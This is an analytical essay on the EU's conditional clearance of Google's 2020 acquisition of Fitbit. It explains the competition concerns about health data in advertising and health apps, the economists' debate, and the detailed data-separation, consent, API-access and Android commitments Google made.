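# Google's Fitbit commitments as a template for reviewing acquisitions of data-rich AI firms

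## What is a conditional merger clearance, and how did Google's purchase of Fitbit get one?

Merger control is a competition authority's power to review an acquisition and allow it, forbid it or allow it with conditions. A conditional clearance is an approval that rests on binding promises from the merging firms about what they will sell or how they will behave afterwards. EU law calls these promises commitments, and lawyers also call them remedies. On 17 December 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, conditionally cleared Google's purchase of Fitbit, a US maker of fitness trackers and smartwatches. In return, Google promised to keep Fitbit users' health data out of its advertising business and to keep certain technical interfaces open to rivals, both for ten years.

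The European Commission reviews only large deals, which the EU's Merger Regulation of 2004 identifies by turnover. Under the main threshold, the firms must together have worldwide sales above €5 billion, and each must have EU sales above €250 million, unless each makes more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state. Google (€144.6 billion) and Fitbit (€1.3 billion) easily met this threshold, according to the Commission's decision, *Case M.9660* (2020) (recitals 7 and 8). The calculation does not include what a company's data might be worth.

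Firms above the threshold must notify the Commission and may not complete the deal until it has decided. The first phase of review generally takes 25 working days. Most cases end there, because the vast majority of notified mergers raise no competition problem and pass after a routine review, according to *Mergers* (2020), the European Commission's press release on the Fitbit clearance. If the Commission still has "serious doubts" at the end of the first phase, it opens an in-depth second phase, which takes several months. On the day it cleared Fitbit, the Commission had only seven other in-depth investigations under way.

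The legal test is whether the deal would significantly impede effective competition in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or a substantial part of it. The merging firms need not be competitors. A deal can also fail the test because the merged firm could withhold something rivals need, or because the purchase would make an already dominant firm harder to challenge. The authority must therefore set out a theory of harm, an account of how the deal would damage competition. It then clears the deal outright, clears it with commitments or prohibits it. Commitments can secure a clearance in either phase, and Google offered them in both.

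### Selling a business or promising conduct

Remedies are either structural or behavioural. A structural remedy changes who owns what. For example, if two makers of the same product merge, the buyer may have to sell one of the product lines to a third company, which then competes with the merged firm. A behavioural remedy leaves ownership unchanged and sets rules for how the merged firm behaves in future, for instance by requiring it to keep supplying a rival.

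Authorities have traditionally preferred divestitures to behavioural commitments. The usual reason, according to the law firm Linklaters in *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance* (2021), is that a divestiture is permanent and nobody has to watch the firm's conduct afterwards. The European Commission similarly says in recital 856 of the decision that without effective monitoring, behavioural commitments would be "mere declarations of intentions", because a breach that nobody can detect cannot lead it to revoke its approval. Under recital 857, the Commission cannot authorise a deal at all if the commitments are so extensive and complex that it cannot be sufficiently certain the firms will carry them out. The Commission therefore had to meet a demanding standard to accept Google's promises about who may read which data inside its own systems.

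Selling a business also removes a firm's motive to favour it, whereas a firm under a behavioural promise can still profit from whatever the promise forbids and has lawyers who can look for loopholes in the wording.

One argument for accepting promises about conduct is that some markets change quickly. Japan's competition authority, the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), wrote in its contribution to the OECD's *Cross-border Mergers* (2024) that structural measures are the general rule, but that conduct measures may suit a market whose structure is changing rapidly because of technology. Linklaters, however, argues that long promises fit awkwardly in a young, fast-moving market, because if the problem outlasts them, no solution remains, and if it disappears early, Google has to ask for a revision.

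The more practical argument in this case is that there was little to sell. Google and Fitbit hardly competed, and the Commission worried about what Google might do with Fitbit's data and with Android, Google's smartphone operating system. Because Fitbit's data came from its devices, selling the part that caused the worry would have nearly undone the deal, so the realistic choice was between accepting promises and prohibiting the purchase. The Commission had accepted behavioural remedies from technology firms before, including in Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn, but according to Linklaters it had never accepted a "data silo", which keeps one set of data apart from the rest of the company. It had also usually settled for commitments lasting five years.

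### What Google was buying

Fitbit was founded in 2007 and launched its first fitness tracker in 2009 and its first smartwatch in 2017. It earned most of its revenue from such devices, but also ran an app and an online dashboard for their users (recitals 4 and 33 of the decision). It had once led the market for wearable devices, but by the time of the deal it had lost share to Apple, Xiaomi, Samsung and Huawei (Competition Policy International, *EU Clears Google's $2.1B Fitbit Deal*, 2020). It still had about 29 million active users worldwide (Cheik-Hussein, *ACCC to consider legal action against Google over Fitbit acquisition*, 2021).

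Those users supplied unusually intimate data. A typical wrist-worn device of the period counted steps, calories, distance, floors climbed and minutes of activity, and measured heart rate and the length and quality of sleep. The most advanced trackers also measured oxygen saturation. A device could combine these readings with location, taken from its own GPS or from the phone it was paired with (recitals 28, 37 and 38). Users also entered details such as food, water, weight and menstrual cycles in the Fitbit app, and some owned Fitbit's connected scales. With a user's consent, outside health apps could draw on the data through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets one program use the data or functions of another.

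The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) set out its first concerns in its *Statement of Issues* (2020), which described Fitbit's data as unique and reported market feedback that other wearable datasets were smaller, less reliable and less broad. The European Commission, by contrast, stressed Fitbit's limited share of the fast-growing smartwatch segment, where larger rivals were present. The two views are compatible, since a company can sell a modest number of new watches and still hold years of heart-rate records. An authority therefore had to look beyond Fitbit's market share to find the problem.

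### From the agreement to the closing

On 1 November 2019, Google agreed to buy all of Fitbit's shares for about $2.1 billion (€1.8 billion), and Fitbit's shareholders approved the sale on 13 January 2020 (recital 5). Google presented the purchase as a way to improve its hardware business (McLaughlin, 2021, *Google closes Fitbit deal despite ongoing DOJ review*). It also publicly declared that it would not use Fitbit health and wellness data for its ads, but the ACCC pointed out that this declaration was not binding. Turning it into something an authority could enforce took much of the following year.

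Google formally notified the European Commission of the deal on 15 June 2020, more than seven months after signing it. The first phase of the review was due to end on 20 July, according to *ACCC Flags Google's Purchase Of Fitbit* (2020) in the Australian trade magazine B&T. But Google offered commitments on 13 July, which gave the Commission ten more working days under the Merger Regulation.

This first offer covered only advertising. For five years, Google would keep sensor and location data from wrist-worn devices away from its advertising services. The next day, the European Commission sent the text to customers and competitors, a step it calls a market test. Most respondents found the technical separation workable (recital 868), but most also doubted that the offer would remove the concern about advertising (recital 869), and an overwhelming majority thought five years was too short (recital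 881). The Commission largely agreed. It wrote that a data silo might be suitable in concept (recital 887), but that this one left out data users typed in themselves, defined Google's advertising business too narrowly, and did not settle how Google would stop algorithms trained on the protected data from influencing advertising (recitals 889 to 891). On 4 August 2020 it opened the in-depth investigation and said it would also look at digital healthcare and rival makers of wearable devices.

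In the second phase, the Commission sent Google and Fitbit seventeen further requests for information and wrote to roughly 250 other companies, just over 100 of which replied. Over the whole case, the two firms handed over more than a million documents, about three-quarters of them from Fitbit (recitals 23 and 25).

Google made its second offer on 28 September, now with three commitments: one on advertising, one on outside apps' access to Fitbit data, and one on the Android interfaces that competing watches need. After another market test, the Commission passed on the criticisms in calls on eight days between 9 October and 3 November, and the two sides twice agreed to extend the timetable, by fifteen working days in total (recitals 13 to 17). Google filed the final text on 4 November. A committee of the member states' competition authorities gave a positive opinion on 1 December, and the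 Commission cleared the purchase on 17 December.

In a conditional clearance, the merging firms write the conditions, not the authority. Rivals and customers criticize the proposed conditions, and the authority asks the firms for revisions until it can either accept the package or refuse the deal. Outsiders therefore have a real influence on the text, which is why Google's first and final offers differ a good deal. However, the buyer always writes the first draft, and the work has to fit into a statutory timetable.

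Before closing the purchase on 14 January 2021, Google had to appoint a Monitoring Trustee, an independent body that checks whether the firm keeps its promises.

### How the other reviews ended

Google had also notified the deal in Australia, Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States, and it closed without clearance from Australia or the United States, according to Linklaters.

South Africa approved Google's purchase of Fitbit with conditions on 22 December 2020, as BusinessLIVE's *Competition watchdog grants conditional approval for Google-Fitbit deal* (2020) reported that day. The country's Competition Commission had found that the deal was likely to prevent or lessen competition substantially, according to its *Notification to Approve with Conditions the Transaction* (2021). Google sold no wearable devices in South Africa.

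The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) cleared the deal on 14 January 2021 subject to remedies. It had taken up the case on its own initiative because the deal fell below Japan's notification thresholds, according to Digital Policy Alert's *JFTC clears Google's acquisition of Fitbit subject to proposed remedies* (2021). The JFTC explained in the OECD's paper that it approved the same trustee as the European Commission.

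Australia never cleared Google's purchase of Fitbit. On 22 December 2020 the ACCC rejected Google's proposed undertaking because it doubted that it could monitor and enforce a long-term commitment of this kind. Google completed the purchase anyway, and the ACCC's review became an enforcement investigation. The ACCC's public register entry, *Google LLC proposed acquisition of Fitbit Inc* (2020), states that no further updates will appear there, and Fitbit is not among the 2021 merger outcomes that Australia listed in the OECD's *Annual Report on Competition Policy Developments in Australia* (2022). If the investigation has ended, it seems to have done so without a public result.

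The US Justice Department had neither approved nor challenged the deal when Google closed it. The department said that day that its investigation "remains ongoing", as McLaughlin reported, and it does not appear to have announced a result since.

Differences in merger law explain much of this variation. In the EU, a buyer has to wait for the Commission's decision. In the United States, firms can close once they have supplied the information the government asked for and a waiting period has run out. After that, the government has to go to court to block or unwind the deal. Australia did not require notification at the time. Google could therefore close with two reviews still open without breaking any rule about timing.

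The European, Japanese and South African authorities were in large part judging one design, so their approvals are not three separate verdicts in favour of the remedy. The JFTC discussed both the need for remedies and their content with the European, Australian and South African authorities, according to the OECD's *Co-operative Antitrust in Remedy Design* (2025), and the South African conditions refer directly to Google's European commitments. Australia, which took part in the same discussions, rejected what ITPro's *Google closes Fitbit deal despite ongoing legal probes* described as the same commitments.

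The European Commission examined Google's purchase of Fitbit largely as a deal for data and approved it on promises about data, although Google spoke of hardware. Buyers now acquire AI firms for their data, users and compute (the chips, data centres and cloud capacity used to train and run AI models). Whether promises like Google's would protect competition in those deals depends first on what the Commission feared from Google owning Fitbit's data on steps, sleep and heart rate.

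## What harm did the Commission expect from Fitbit's data?

The European Commission feared that Google would use Fitbit's data to target advertising in ways that rivals could not match, and would cut off health apps that relied on the data. The Commission also considered whether the data would strengthen Google's search engine or give Google an advantage in digital healthcare, and concluded that neither was likely. Economists criticized the healthcare conclusion most. That conclusion also shaped the remedy, because Google only had to make promises about harms that the Commission accepted.

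### When the merging firms do not compete

Because Google and Fitbit hardly competed, the Commission relied on paragraph 36 of its 2004 Horizontal Merger Guidelines. Under that paragraph, a merger can harm competition if the merged firm gains so much control over an asset that rivals find it harder to enter or expand in a market (recital 401). In this case the asset was Fitbit's data and the devices that would keep producing more of it. New guidelines will replace the 2004 text for mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

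To assess Fitbit's data, the Commission asked the main makers of wearable devices for figures on their databases and compared them on volume, variety, velocity and value (recital 418). Volume is the amount of data, which the Commission measured partly in user-days. A company that collects data from ten people on one day and thirteen on the next has 23 user-days. Variety is the range of data types, such as steps, sleep and heart rate, and velocity is how often new readings arrive. Value is what the data is worth to a company that uses it, which is much harder to quantify.

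### Better-targeted advertising

The Commission's main finding concerned search advertising, the ads that appear next to search results. It also looked at display advertising (banners and similar ads on other websites) and ad tech, the software that places ads.

Companies that answered the Commission's questionnaires thought Fitbit's data would let Google build more detailed profiles. One gave the example of a maker of €500 triathlon suits, which can already bid on the search words "triathlon" and "gear" but with Fitbit's data could show its ads only to people who seem to be triathletes (recital 431). Another imagined advertisers reaching people whose heartbeat suggested a higher cardiac risk (recital 446). Respondents agreed less about location data, since Android phones already gave Google most of it. Google mainly lacked this data for people who wore a Fitbit but carried an iPhone without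 Google's location tracking (recital 448). Many respondents competed with Google or bought advertising from it, so their answers are not neutral evidence.

Google had more than 90% of search advertising in every national market for which the Commission could calculate a share (recital 439). A new rival would need to invest heavily in a search engine and in advertising technology, and no single advertiser was big enough to bargain with Google (recitals 459 and 462). Rivals could not easily buy similar data, because no other maker of wearables seemed to offer its data for advertising (recital 457). The Commission therefore expected Google to further marginalise its few remaining rivals in search advertising, and then to raise prices or let quality and innovation decline (recital 454).

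The Commission was more confident that Fitbit's data was useful for display advertising than for search advertising, where it wrote only that the data's relevance "cannot be excluded" (recital 434). Yet its finding of harm was firm for search and tentative for display, because Google's market position was weaker in display. On this reasoning, an authority may object to a modest gain in data if the buyer is already dominant in the market where it would use that data.

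Google replied that Fitbit had few users compared with Google's own services. It estimated that the data could improve the targeting of ads that brought in at most 0.5% of its search advertising revenue and at most 0.5% of its display revenue (recital 424). The Commission gave no estimate of its own. It answered that Google would be buying the ability to collect more data, and that Google's analytics might let it draw conclusions about far more people than Fitbit's users (recital 455).

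Google's figure of 0.5% is only partly reassuring, because its rivals were so small that the same amount of money is a much larger share of their revenue. If Google takes €90 of every €100 spent on search ads, 0.5% of its revenue is 45 cents, while all its rivals together take €10. The ads that Fitbit data could improve would be worth 4.5% of the rivals' revenue. But that is an upper limit on the ads affected, and only part of the money would otherwise have gone to a rival, so the figure does not prove harm.

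Google also objected that the Commission had invented an "efficiency offence" (recital 425). If better data makes Google's ads more useful and rivals struggle to keep up, that looks like ordinary competition. Google argued that the Commission had to quantify the improvement and then prove that the harm outweighed it. The Commission accepted that Google's services might improve in the short term. But it thought that Google, facing weaker rivals, would later charge more and innovate less, and that this would probably harm advertisers and publishers more than the improvement had helped them (recital 467). It did not quantify the benefit or the harm.

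Even Régibeau, the Commission's chief competition economist at the time, had doubts about this theory. In *Why I agree with the Google-Fitbit decision* (2021), he gave his personal view that a deal should not be blocked just because it makes a firm more efficient. In advertising, he would worry only if the purchase deprived rivals of similar data, which he thought unlikely because health data is not particularly scarce. He had also looked for evidence of how much more precise customer data improves ad targeting, but found none.

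He still supported the decision. The advertising theory makes most sense as a precaution, because the risk was plausible though unmeasured and Google's public pledge to keep the data out of its ads was not binding. Market participants also reminded the Commission that Google had not behaved as it said it would after earlier acquisitions, such as that of the AI company DeepMind (footnote 303).

### Search and healthcare

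Google's position in general search was as strong as in search advertising. Its share in 2019 was above 90% in almost every country of the European Economic Area and reached 98.5% in Poland (recital 471). The Commission still dismissed the theory that Fitbit's data would harm competition in general search, because data on what people type and click is much more useful to a search engine than data on how they sleep (recitals 472 and 473). A finding of harm therefore required the data to be useful in the market where the buyer was dominant.

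The digital healthcare theory was that Google would combine Fitbit's data with its own and develop health services that nobody else could match. The Commission dismissed it mainly because a comparison of databases showed that other makers of wearables collected a similar amount of data, of similar variety and at a similar frequency (recital 483). The recital gives no result for the data's value. The Commission also pointed to health data from phones, apps, electronic health records and workplace wellness programmes.

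The Commission then looked at four businesses in which Google might use the data: cloud and data analytics, patient monitoring, data for medical research and corporate wellness programmes. Each already had established suppliers (recitals 490 to 494). Amazon had just launched Halo, a health band with its own app, and could combine the band's readings with its data on people's shopping (recital 495). The Commission concluded from Google's internal documents that Fitbit users' data was "clearly not at the centre" of Google's reasons for the purchase (recital 488). The companies that complained about Google's health plans could not name a particular market or explain how the harm would come about (footnote 313).

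These findings can be reconciled with the ones on advertising, where the Commission had treated the same data as something rivals could not replace. Wearable makers did not supply data for advertising, but they did let health apps use it when customers agreed, so the data was scarcer for advertising than for health apps. The Commission's comparison is weaker, because it measured Fitbit's database against those of other wearable makers, whereas critics were worried about Fitbit's database combined with Google's. The example of Amazon partly answers that objection, but Amazon's Halo wearable was on sale only in the United States.

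### Cutting off the health apps

The Commission accepted that Google might harm other companies in digital healthcare by withholding Fitbit's data from them. This kind of harm is called input foreclosure, in which the merged firm denies other companies something they need to compete with it, or supplies it on worse terms. Outside apps and websites could use Fitbit's API, which the decision calls the Web API, for free. Its users included the fitness app Strava, the US insurers Humana and UnitedHealthcare, and the US National Institutes of Health (recital 505).

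In such a case the Commission asks whether the firm could do this, whether it would profit from doing it, and whether competition would suffer (recital 499). Google would clearly be able to, since it would control the API and there was no other way to reach Fitbit users' data (recitals 516 to 518). To assess Google's motive, the Commission relied on what market participants told it. One reasoned that Google must expect to profit elsewhere, because it was paying a large premium for Fitbit while offering to keep the data out of advertising (recital 523). Google answered that open APIs were normal in the industry and that closing this one would make Fitbit's devices less attractive (recital 508). The Commission thought start-ups in a young industry would suffer and Fitbit users would lose apps they liked (recitals 526 to 529).

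The Commission's reasoning here is thinner than in the advertising part. It agreed that Fitbit was not a unique source of health data (recital 515). It found that companies nonetheless needed access because only Fitbit could supply data on Fitbit's users, but the same is true of any company and its own customers. The better argument is that, without access, a start-up with many Fitbit users among its customers would lose part of what it offers them. An open API from another watchmaker would not help those people unless they also bought another watch.

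On each of the three questions, the Commission concluded only that the harmful answer "cannot be excluded" (recitals 520, 525 and 530). That wording seems to fall short of the standard of proof in merger cases, which Régibeau describes as a balance of probabilities. Such a finding may be enough when a case ends in commitments, because the buyer then has little reason to challenge it in court. It would have been a weak basis for prohibiting the deal, and Régibeau thought the EU's General Court would almost certainly have overturned a prohibition.

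### Where privacy came in

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limited what Google could do with Fitbit's data. A company that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one, and it may process health data only under certain exceptions, such as the user's consent (recitals 405 and 407). The Commission left it to the data protection authorities to decide whether these rules allowed Google to combine its data with Fitbit's. It assumed that the firms could lawfully do so, and added that its assessment of the merger would be the same if they could not (recital 411). It also concluded that the rules did not remove the risk to rivals (recital 412). That conclusion is reasonable, since a user's consent can make combining the data lawful without making it easier for rivals to compete.

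Some critics wanted the Commission to treat the loss of privacy as a harm in its own right. Free services often collect their users' data in exchange, so taking more data or protecting it less well is in effect a price increase. The campaign group Privacy International told the Commission that dominant firms have little incentive to protect privacy, and that the purchase would reduce the remaining pressure on Google (recital 452).

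The Commission responded to privacy concerns in two footnotes. It had found no evidence that wearables manufacturers competed on privacy. It added that the GDPR set a high standard and left companies little room to differ, and that Google was not yet selling wearables, so the merger removed no competitor on privacy (footnote 300). Critics had also warned that people do not know how companies use their data and cannot control it. The Commission replied that the GDPR was designed to address this problem (footnote 299).

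The argument that the GDPR leaves companies little room to differ on privacy is unconvincing, because the law sets only a minimum. A company can promise more, as Google did when it said it would keep Fitbit's health data out of its ads. Régibeau made a better argument. He accepted that the handling of personal data is part of a product's quality, but thought that Fitbit users who disliked Google's practices had plenty of other devices to choose from. Those alternatives are more useful to first-time buyers than to people with ten years of records at Fitbit.

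### The case for harm in health and insurance

In May 2020, *Google-Fitbit merger*, a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, listed health among the areas where the purchase could put Google in an "unparalleled position". The economists Bourreau, Caffarra and colleagues made the argument most fully in *Google/Fitbit will monetise health data and harm consumers*, while the Commission was still deciding. They accepted that advertising was a real concern but thought that health and insurance mattered more. None of them was working for a party to the case, but some had consulted for Google's competitors on other matters, and a party opposed to Google was a client of CRA, the consultancy with which Caffarra worked.

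Bourreau and colleagues worried most that Google would know too much about individual people. If half of an insurer's customers cost it €100 a year each and the other half €300, a premium of €200 covers its costs. A company that can recognise the cheaper half offers them insurance for €190. They save €10 each and the company earns €90 on each of them, but the original insurer is left with the expensive half and has to charge €300. In the extreme, they argued, the market could unravel and some people would find no cover at all. A company with this knowledge could also help insurers write policies that exclude the treatments a customer is likely to need.

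In their view, other wearable makers could not do the same because they lacked Google's data on what people search for, watch and buy, and where they go. If many companies had such data, competition might pass the benefits on to customers, but a single company would keep most of the gain. They concluded that giving rivals access to Fitbit's data would not be an adequate remedy. A promise about advertising would not be enough either, because Google could study the link between health and other behaviour in some Fitbit users and then predict the health of billions of people who had never worn a Fitbit.

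They also expected Google to favour Fitbit over other watches. Google could sell Fitbit's devices below cost, make Android work less well with rival watches, or demand the rivals' health data in return for good access to Android. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of Google's plans, and instead cited its many health projects and an August 2020 announcement that its sister company Verily would offer insurance.

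Régibeau disagreed on almost every point. He wrote that if the Commission had blocked the purchase, Google would still have moved into digital health, only later. He had seen no evidence that combining Google's data with Fitbit's would produce large gains, and even if it did, Google would be one of several potential entrants. More information about people's health might also lead to better diagnoses and fairer premiums. If society does not want insurers to use such information, he argued, it should ban the practice for everyone rather than only for Google through a merger review.

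Régibeau's argument for general rules is strong for insurance pricing, since any insurer could misuse health data. It does not really answer the claim that Google's other data set it apart from other companies. That claim depends on how much better Google could predict illness with both sets of data than with one, which neither side had established. The Commission was also stricter about evidence here than it had been with advertising, where it accepted a theory without an estimate of the data's value. This was presumably because Google was dominant in search advertising and a newcomer in healthcare.

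Later critics have been harsher. In *Google's hidden empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) count the Fitbit clearance among the failures of competition authorities to control mergers between firms at different levels of a supply chain. They blame an economic approach that demands so much proof of harm from these mergers that authorities can hardly ever show it. Their example is Google's purchase of the advertising technology company DoubleClick, which the European Commission cleared without conditions in 2008. The Commission thought Google was unlikely to use DoubleClick to shut out rivals, but Blankertz and colleagues argue that Google later did. They write that the Commission "essentially dismissed" outside concerns in both cases. That is too strong for Fitbit, where the Commission accepted the concerns about advertising and the Web API, but it fairly describes how the Commission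 treated the healthcare theory.

### What two economic models add

Chen, Choe and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Mergers and Personalization*, used Google and Fitbit as the motivating example for a formal model. It has one market for devices that collect data and one for a service that can use the data, such as digital healthcare, with two companies competing in each. Healthcare customers have different tastes, which the model represents by spreading them evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with one company at each end. The further a customer is from a company, the less its standard product suits them. Before any merger both healthcare companies charge 1 and each serves half the line. (Prices in the model are profit margins, so a price of 0 just covers costs.)

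One of the healthcare companies then merges with a device maker and learns the tastes of some customers, so it can offer each of them a tailored product at an individual price. Suppose it has data on the 30% of customers closest to it. It can now cut its ordinary price to attract other people without losing money on these customers. In the model, its ordinary price is 0.6, the rival lowers its price to 0.8, and the profiled customer whose taste fits the merged firm best pays 1.8. All the profiled customers are worse off than before, despite getting a better-fitting product, and everyone else is better off. Customers as a whole gain slightly, while the rival's profit falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Customers as a whole can lose if the data covers more than about seven-eighths of them and the firm is good at using it.

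Device prices fall because each device sold now brings in data that earns money in healthcare. How far they fall depends on the extra benefit customers get from using the merged firm's two products together. If that benefit is 1 on the model's scale, the device's price drops from 1.5 to about 0.8 and its maker's market share rises from 37.5% to about 55%. If the benefit is 2 or more, the firm sells the device below cost and takes over both markets. Customers may still do well while the rivals are waiting to come back, but once the rivals have left for good, customers in both markets are worse off than before the merger.

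Cheaper watches would therefore be poor evidence that such a merger is good for consumers. But the model does not show that the Fitbit deal was harmful, because nobody had measured the extra benefit its results depend on. It also assumes that a person's taste in devices reveals exactly what they want from healthcare. Its main version leaves out differences in health risk, which were central to Bourreau and colleagues' argument about insurance.

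In the main example of a later paper, *Data-Driven Mergers* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2023), a device maker has no competitors, and two companies compete in a second market where data improves their products. The result depends on whether the device maker could have sold its data to one of them without the merger. Suppose that the device maker has no costs, that the number of devices it sells is 2 minus the price, and that each unit of data adds 1 to the value of the second product.

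If the data cannot be sold, an independent device maker has no reason to consider it when setting its price, and charges 1. After a merger, the device maker lowers its price to about 0.76 to attract more customers, because they bring data. Customers gain in both markets.

If the data can be sold, the independent device maker sells it to the highest bidder. Each bidder is willing to pay a lot, partly because it does not want to face a competitor that has the data. More data would make that competitor a greater threat, so the device maker has a strong reason to collect a lot of it and charges only about 0.67 to do so. A merger removes this reason, so the price rises to 0.76, the merged firm collects less data, and customers lose in both markets.

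All this assumes that companies use data to give customers a better deal. If they use it to get more money out of customers, the merger, according to de Cornière and Taylor, benefits people who buy devices and harms customers in the second market, whether or not the data could have been sold.

Fitbit did not supply its data for advertising, and the Commission found no sign that it planned to (footnote 281), so the version of the model in which data cannot be sold is the closest fit for advertising. The Web API is harder to classify, because Fitbit shared data with many companies at users' request and charged nothing. If Fitbit counts as a case without trade in data, the model supports the merger as long as Google uses the data to improve its products. But de Cornière and Taylor warn that if privacy rules prevented the trade, a merger may be a way around them, and an authority should then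 give less weight to the benefits.

Neither model tests the Commission's theory about advertising. In both, the companies in the data-using market start out as equals, whereas Google already had more than 90% of search advertising. De Cornière and Taylor also deliberately leave aside the exclusion of rivals. The models do suggest that how a company uses its data matters a great deal, which volume, variety and velocity don't measure.

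### How the accepted harm limited the remedy

Commitments have to remove the competition concerns the Commission identifies. Google had to keep Fitbit's health data away from its advertising business because the Commission had accepted that the deal would harm competition in advertising. It also had to keep the Web API open because the Commission had accepted that Google might cut off health apps. Google's Android commitment addressed a separate concern that it would make rival watches work less well with Android phones.

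The Commission had dismissed the theory of harm about Google's own use of the data in healthcare, so the commitments did not have to prevent that use. Google's other services, including any health products, could use the data if the user agreed. The final text requires Google to give every user in the European Economic Area that choice (recital 944).

Some companies tried to raise healthcare again when the Commission consulted the market on Google's second offer. One wanted outside companies to be able to use the same Fitbit data as Google. It called preserving the access that Fitbit already gave "clearly insufficient", because Google would find new uses for the data (recitals 920 to 922). Its demand suggests that it saw harm in Google's own use of the data. The Commission did not take up the demand. It considered the Web API promise appropriate in principle, but asked for a longer duration,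 a wider geographic scope and better protection against later changes to the terms (recital 941).

Bourreau and colleagues had asked for a much stricter remedy, which would have barred Google from combining health data with its other data in health and insurance markets, with a regulator able to intervene immediately. They doubted that even this would work and would have preferred the Commission to block the purchase. In Chen and colleagues' model, making the merged firm share its data with its healthcare rival benefits healthcare customers and makes a monopoly less likely, but raises device prices. The Commission accepted a narrower promise that protected health apps' existing access to data. Google could still combine Fitbit data with its other data about users who consented, as long as it didn't use the result for advertising.

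## What did Google promise?

Google signed the final commitments on 4 November 2020, and they form Annex A of the European Commission's decision. The promises fill fifteen numbered paragraphs on about five pages, and the definitions take another ten pages. What the promises require depends largely on the definitions. In paragraph 2, for example, "Google commits to maintain Data Separation", and readers need the definitions to know which data Google must separate, and from what.

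### Keeping health data out of advertising

Paragraph 1 forbids Google to use two kinds of data "in or for Google Ads". Measured Body Data is any information about the body, fitness, nutrition or wellness of an identifiable European user that Google or Fitbit collects from a sensor on one of their devices, or that the user types into one of their health apps. Health and Fitness Activity Location Data is the location a device collects while a health app tracks an activity, such as the route of a run. Both definitions include derived data, so a sleep score has the same protection as the readings behind it. Google offered the ACCC an undertaking with nearly the same wording. Its list of protected data has 62 entries, including heart rate, steps, blood glucose, menstrual dates and mood.

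The term "Google Ads" covers more than the product of that name. It includes every current or future Google service that provides search or display advertising, places ads for others or measures their effect, wherever the ads appear. The definition includes Google Analytics, which website owners use to study their visitors, and any advertising business that Fitbit might start.

Paragraph 2 also requires Google to keep the protected data separate from any dataset that its advertising services could use, and an outsider must be able to audit the separation. If an engineer copied heart rates into a table that the advertising systems could read, Google would breach paragraph 2 even if nobody ever opened the table and no ad changed.

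Under paragraph 3, data in a user's Google Account goes into an Access Restricted Data Store, a virtual storage area that only approved people and services can open. If Google combines the protected data with another dataset, the same restrictions apply to the combined dataset. Data in an old Fitbit Account stays separate from Google's datasets, although Google may process it on Fitbit's behalf.

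The people with access may work on engineering, product development, research and "other related business activities", as long as the work does not serve advertising. Google must review each approval and record the person's name, role and reason for access, along with confirmation that the person is not in a reporting line related to Google Ads.

Before using the data, a Google service must explain which types it needs, why, where it will keep them and when it will delete them. If it takes data out of the store, it may keep them only in Temporary Logs, which are time-limited datasets with their own access controls. The Monitoring Trustee supervises the deletion plans, but Annex A sets no maximum number of days before deletion. Google may also change the technical design under the trustee's supervision (paragraph 4).

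### The choice about other services

Under paragraph 5, Google must let each European user grant or deny the use of their Measured Body Data by "Other Google Services", such as Search, Maps, Assistant and YouTube. The decision describes the exceptions to this choice as technical and reasonable (footnote 639), and most of them are. Google does not have to offer the choice before it makes a backup, answers a customer's complaint or investigates fraud.

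The definition also has a much bigger exception, for any service "whose primary purpose is related to users' health and fitness or healthcare". If Google built a product that predicted illness from people's heart rates, it could use Fitbit data without offering the choice in paragraph 5. Google would still have to comply with the GDPR, which normally means asking for consent, but that duty existed before the merger. The exception fits the Commission's view that Google's own use of the data in healthcare would not harm competition. It also means the choice does not cover the services that most worried Bourreau and colleagues.

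Paragraph 5 covers only Measured Body Data, so users cannot rely on it to keep the route of a run from Google Maps. It does not specify a default setting or whether Google must ask about each service separately. The Commission assumed that users would have to give explicit consent (recital 972). Under paragraph 6, the promise is separate from privacy law, and privacy regulators have no jurisdiction over it.

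### Free data for health apps

Google must keep giving outside developers free access to the data that Fitbit shared through its Web API, if the user consents (paragraph 7). The Australian draft lists 35 data types that were open to developers in November 2020, including heart rate. Electrocardiograms, menstrual data and heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats) are on the protected list but not on the developers' list.

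The promise benefits only apps that are available to European users and request the data mainly for health or fitness. Some respondents complained that it did not help companies such as the music service Deezer, but the Commission thought its theory of harm did not cover firms that offer no health services (recitals 926 and 983). Developers may request only the data their apps need, and may not use it for personalised advertising or credit checks or pass it to data brokers. Google may also require an outside security assessment, which the developer may have to pay for.

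Several respondents objected to Fitbit's existing terms, which barred developers from using the data for services that replace or resemble Fitbit's own platform. The Commission let the clause stand, reading it as a ban on clones and noting that Strava competed with Fitbit's app yet was among the top users of the API. Fitbit could not recall ever refusing anyone access (recital 979), but its record as an independent company is weak evidence of how Google would apply the clause. The better safeguard is that any later change to the terms must be "consistent with the spirit" of the promise, and Google must normally notify the trustee ten days before it takes effect.

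The most unusual part is the update mechanism, which adds new data types to the promise. Once at least three of the five largest makers of wrist-worn devices outside China give developers a type of data free of charge, Google must do so too, provided that it collects that type and shows it to its own users. The five exclude Google, Fitbit and certain makers that depend on Google's software. In October 2020 they were Apple, Xiaomi, Huawei, Samsung and Garmin (footnote 640). Google reports newly qualifying types every quarter and then has up to a year to give developers access. For example, if two of the five already share heart rate variability, a third starts sharing it in February 2024, and Google reports this in March 2024, developers must have the data by March 2025.

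According to Linklaters, earlier EU access remedies preserved existing supplies of clearly defined inputs, whereas this one can extend to inputs that did not exist at the time of the decision. The Commission aimed to reproduce what an independent Fitbit would probably have done, which was to keep up with its competitors (recital 975). The remedy may even go further than that, since Fitbit had last added to its API in early 2017.

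But if Google developed a better measure of heart health than anyone else, it would not have to share it until three large rivals shared something equivalent. If it showed the measure only to paying subscribers, it would not have to share it at all, because the definition excludes data that users get exclusively through a paid service. The one-year delay also means that if a type of data qualifies in March 2030, Google can wait until March 2031, by which time the promise will have expired.

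### Rival watches on Android phones

The last set of promises deals with the concern that Google would make rival watches work less well with Android phones.

Annex A lists ten things that a rival watch must be able to do with an Android phone. They include connecting by Bluetooth, showing notifications, replying to text messages, answering calls, controlling music and the camera, and reading the phone's location. Google must provide the APIs for these functions free of charge and on the same terms for all watches, including its own (paragraph 10). It must not make them work worse for rivals (paragraph 11).

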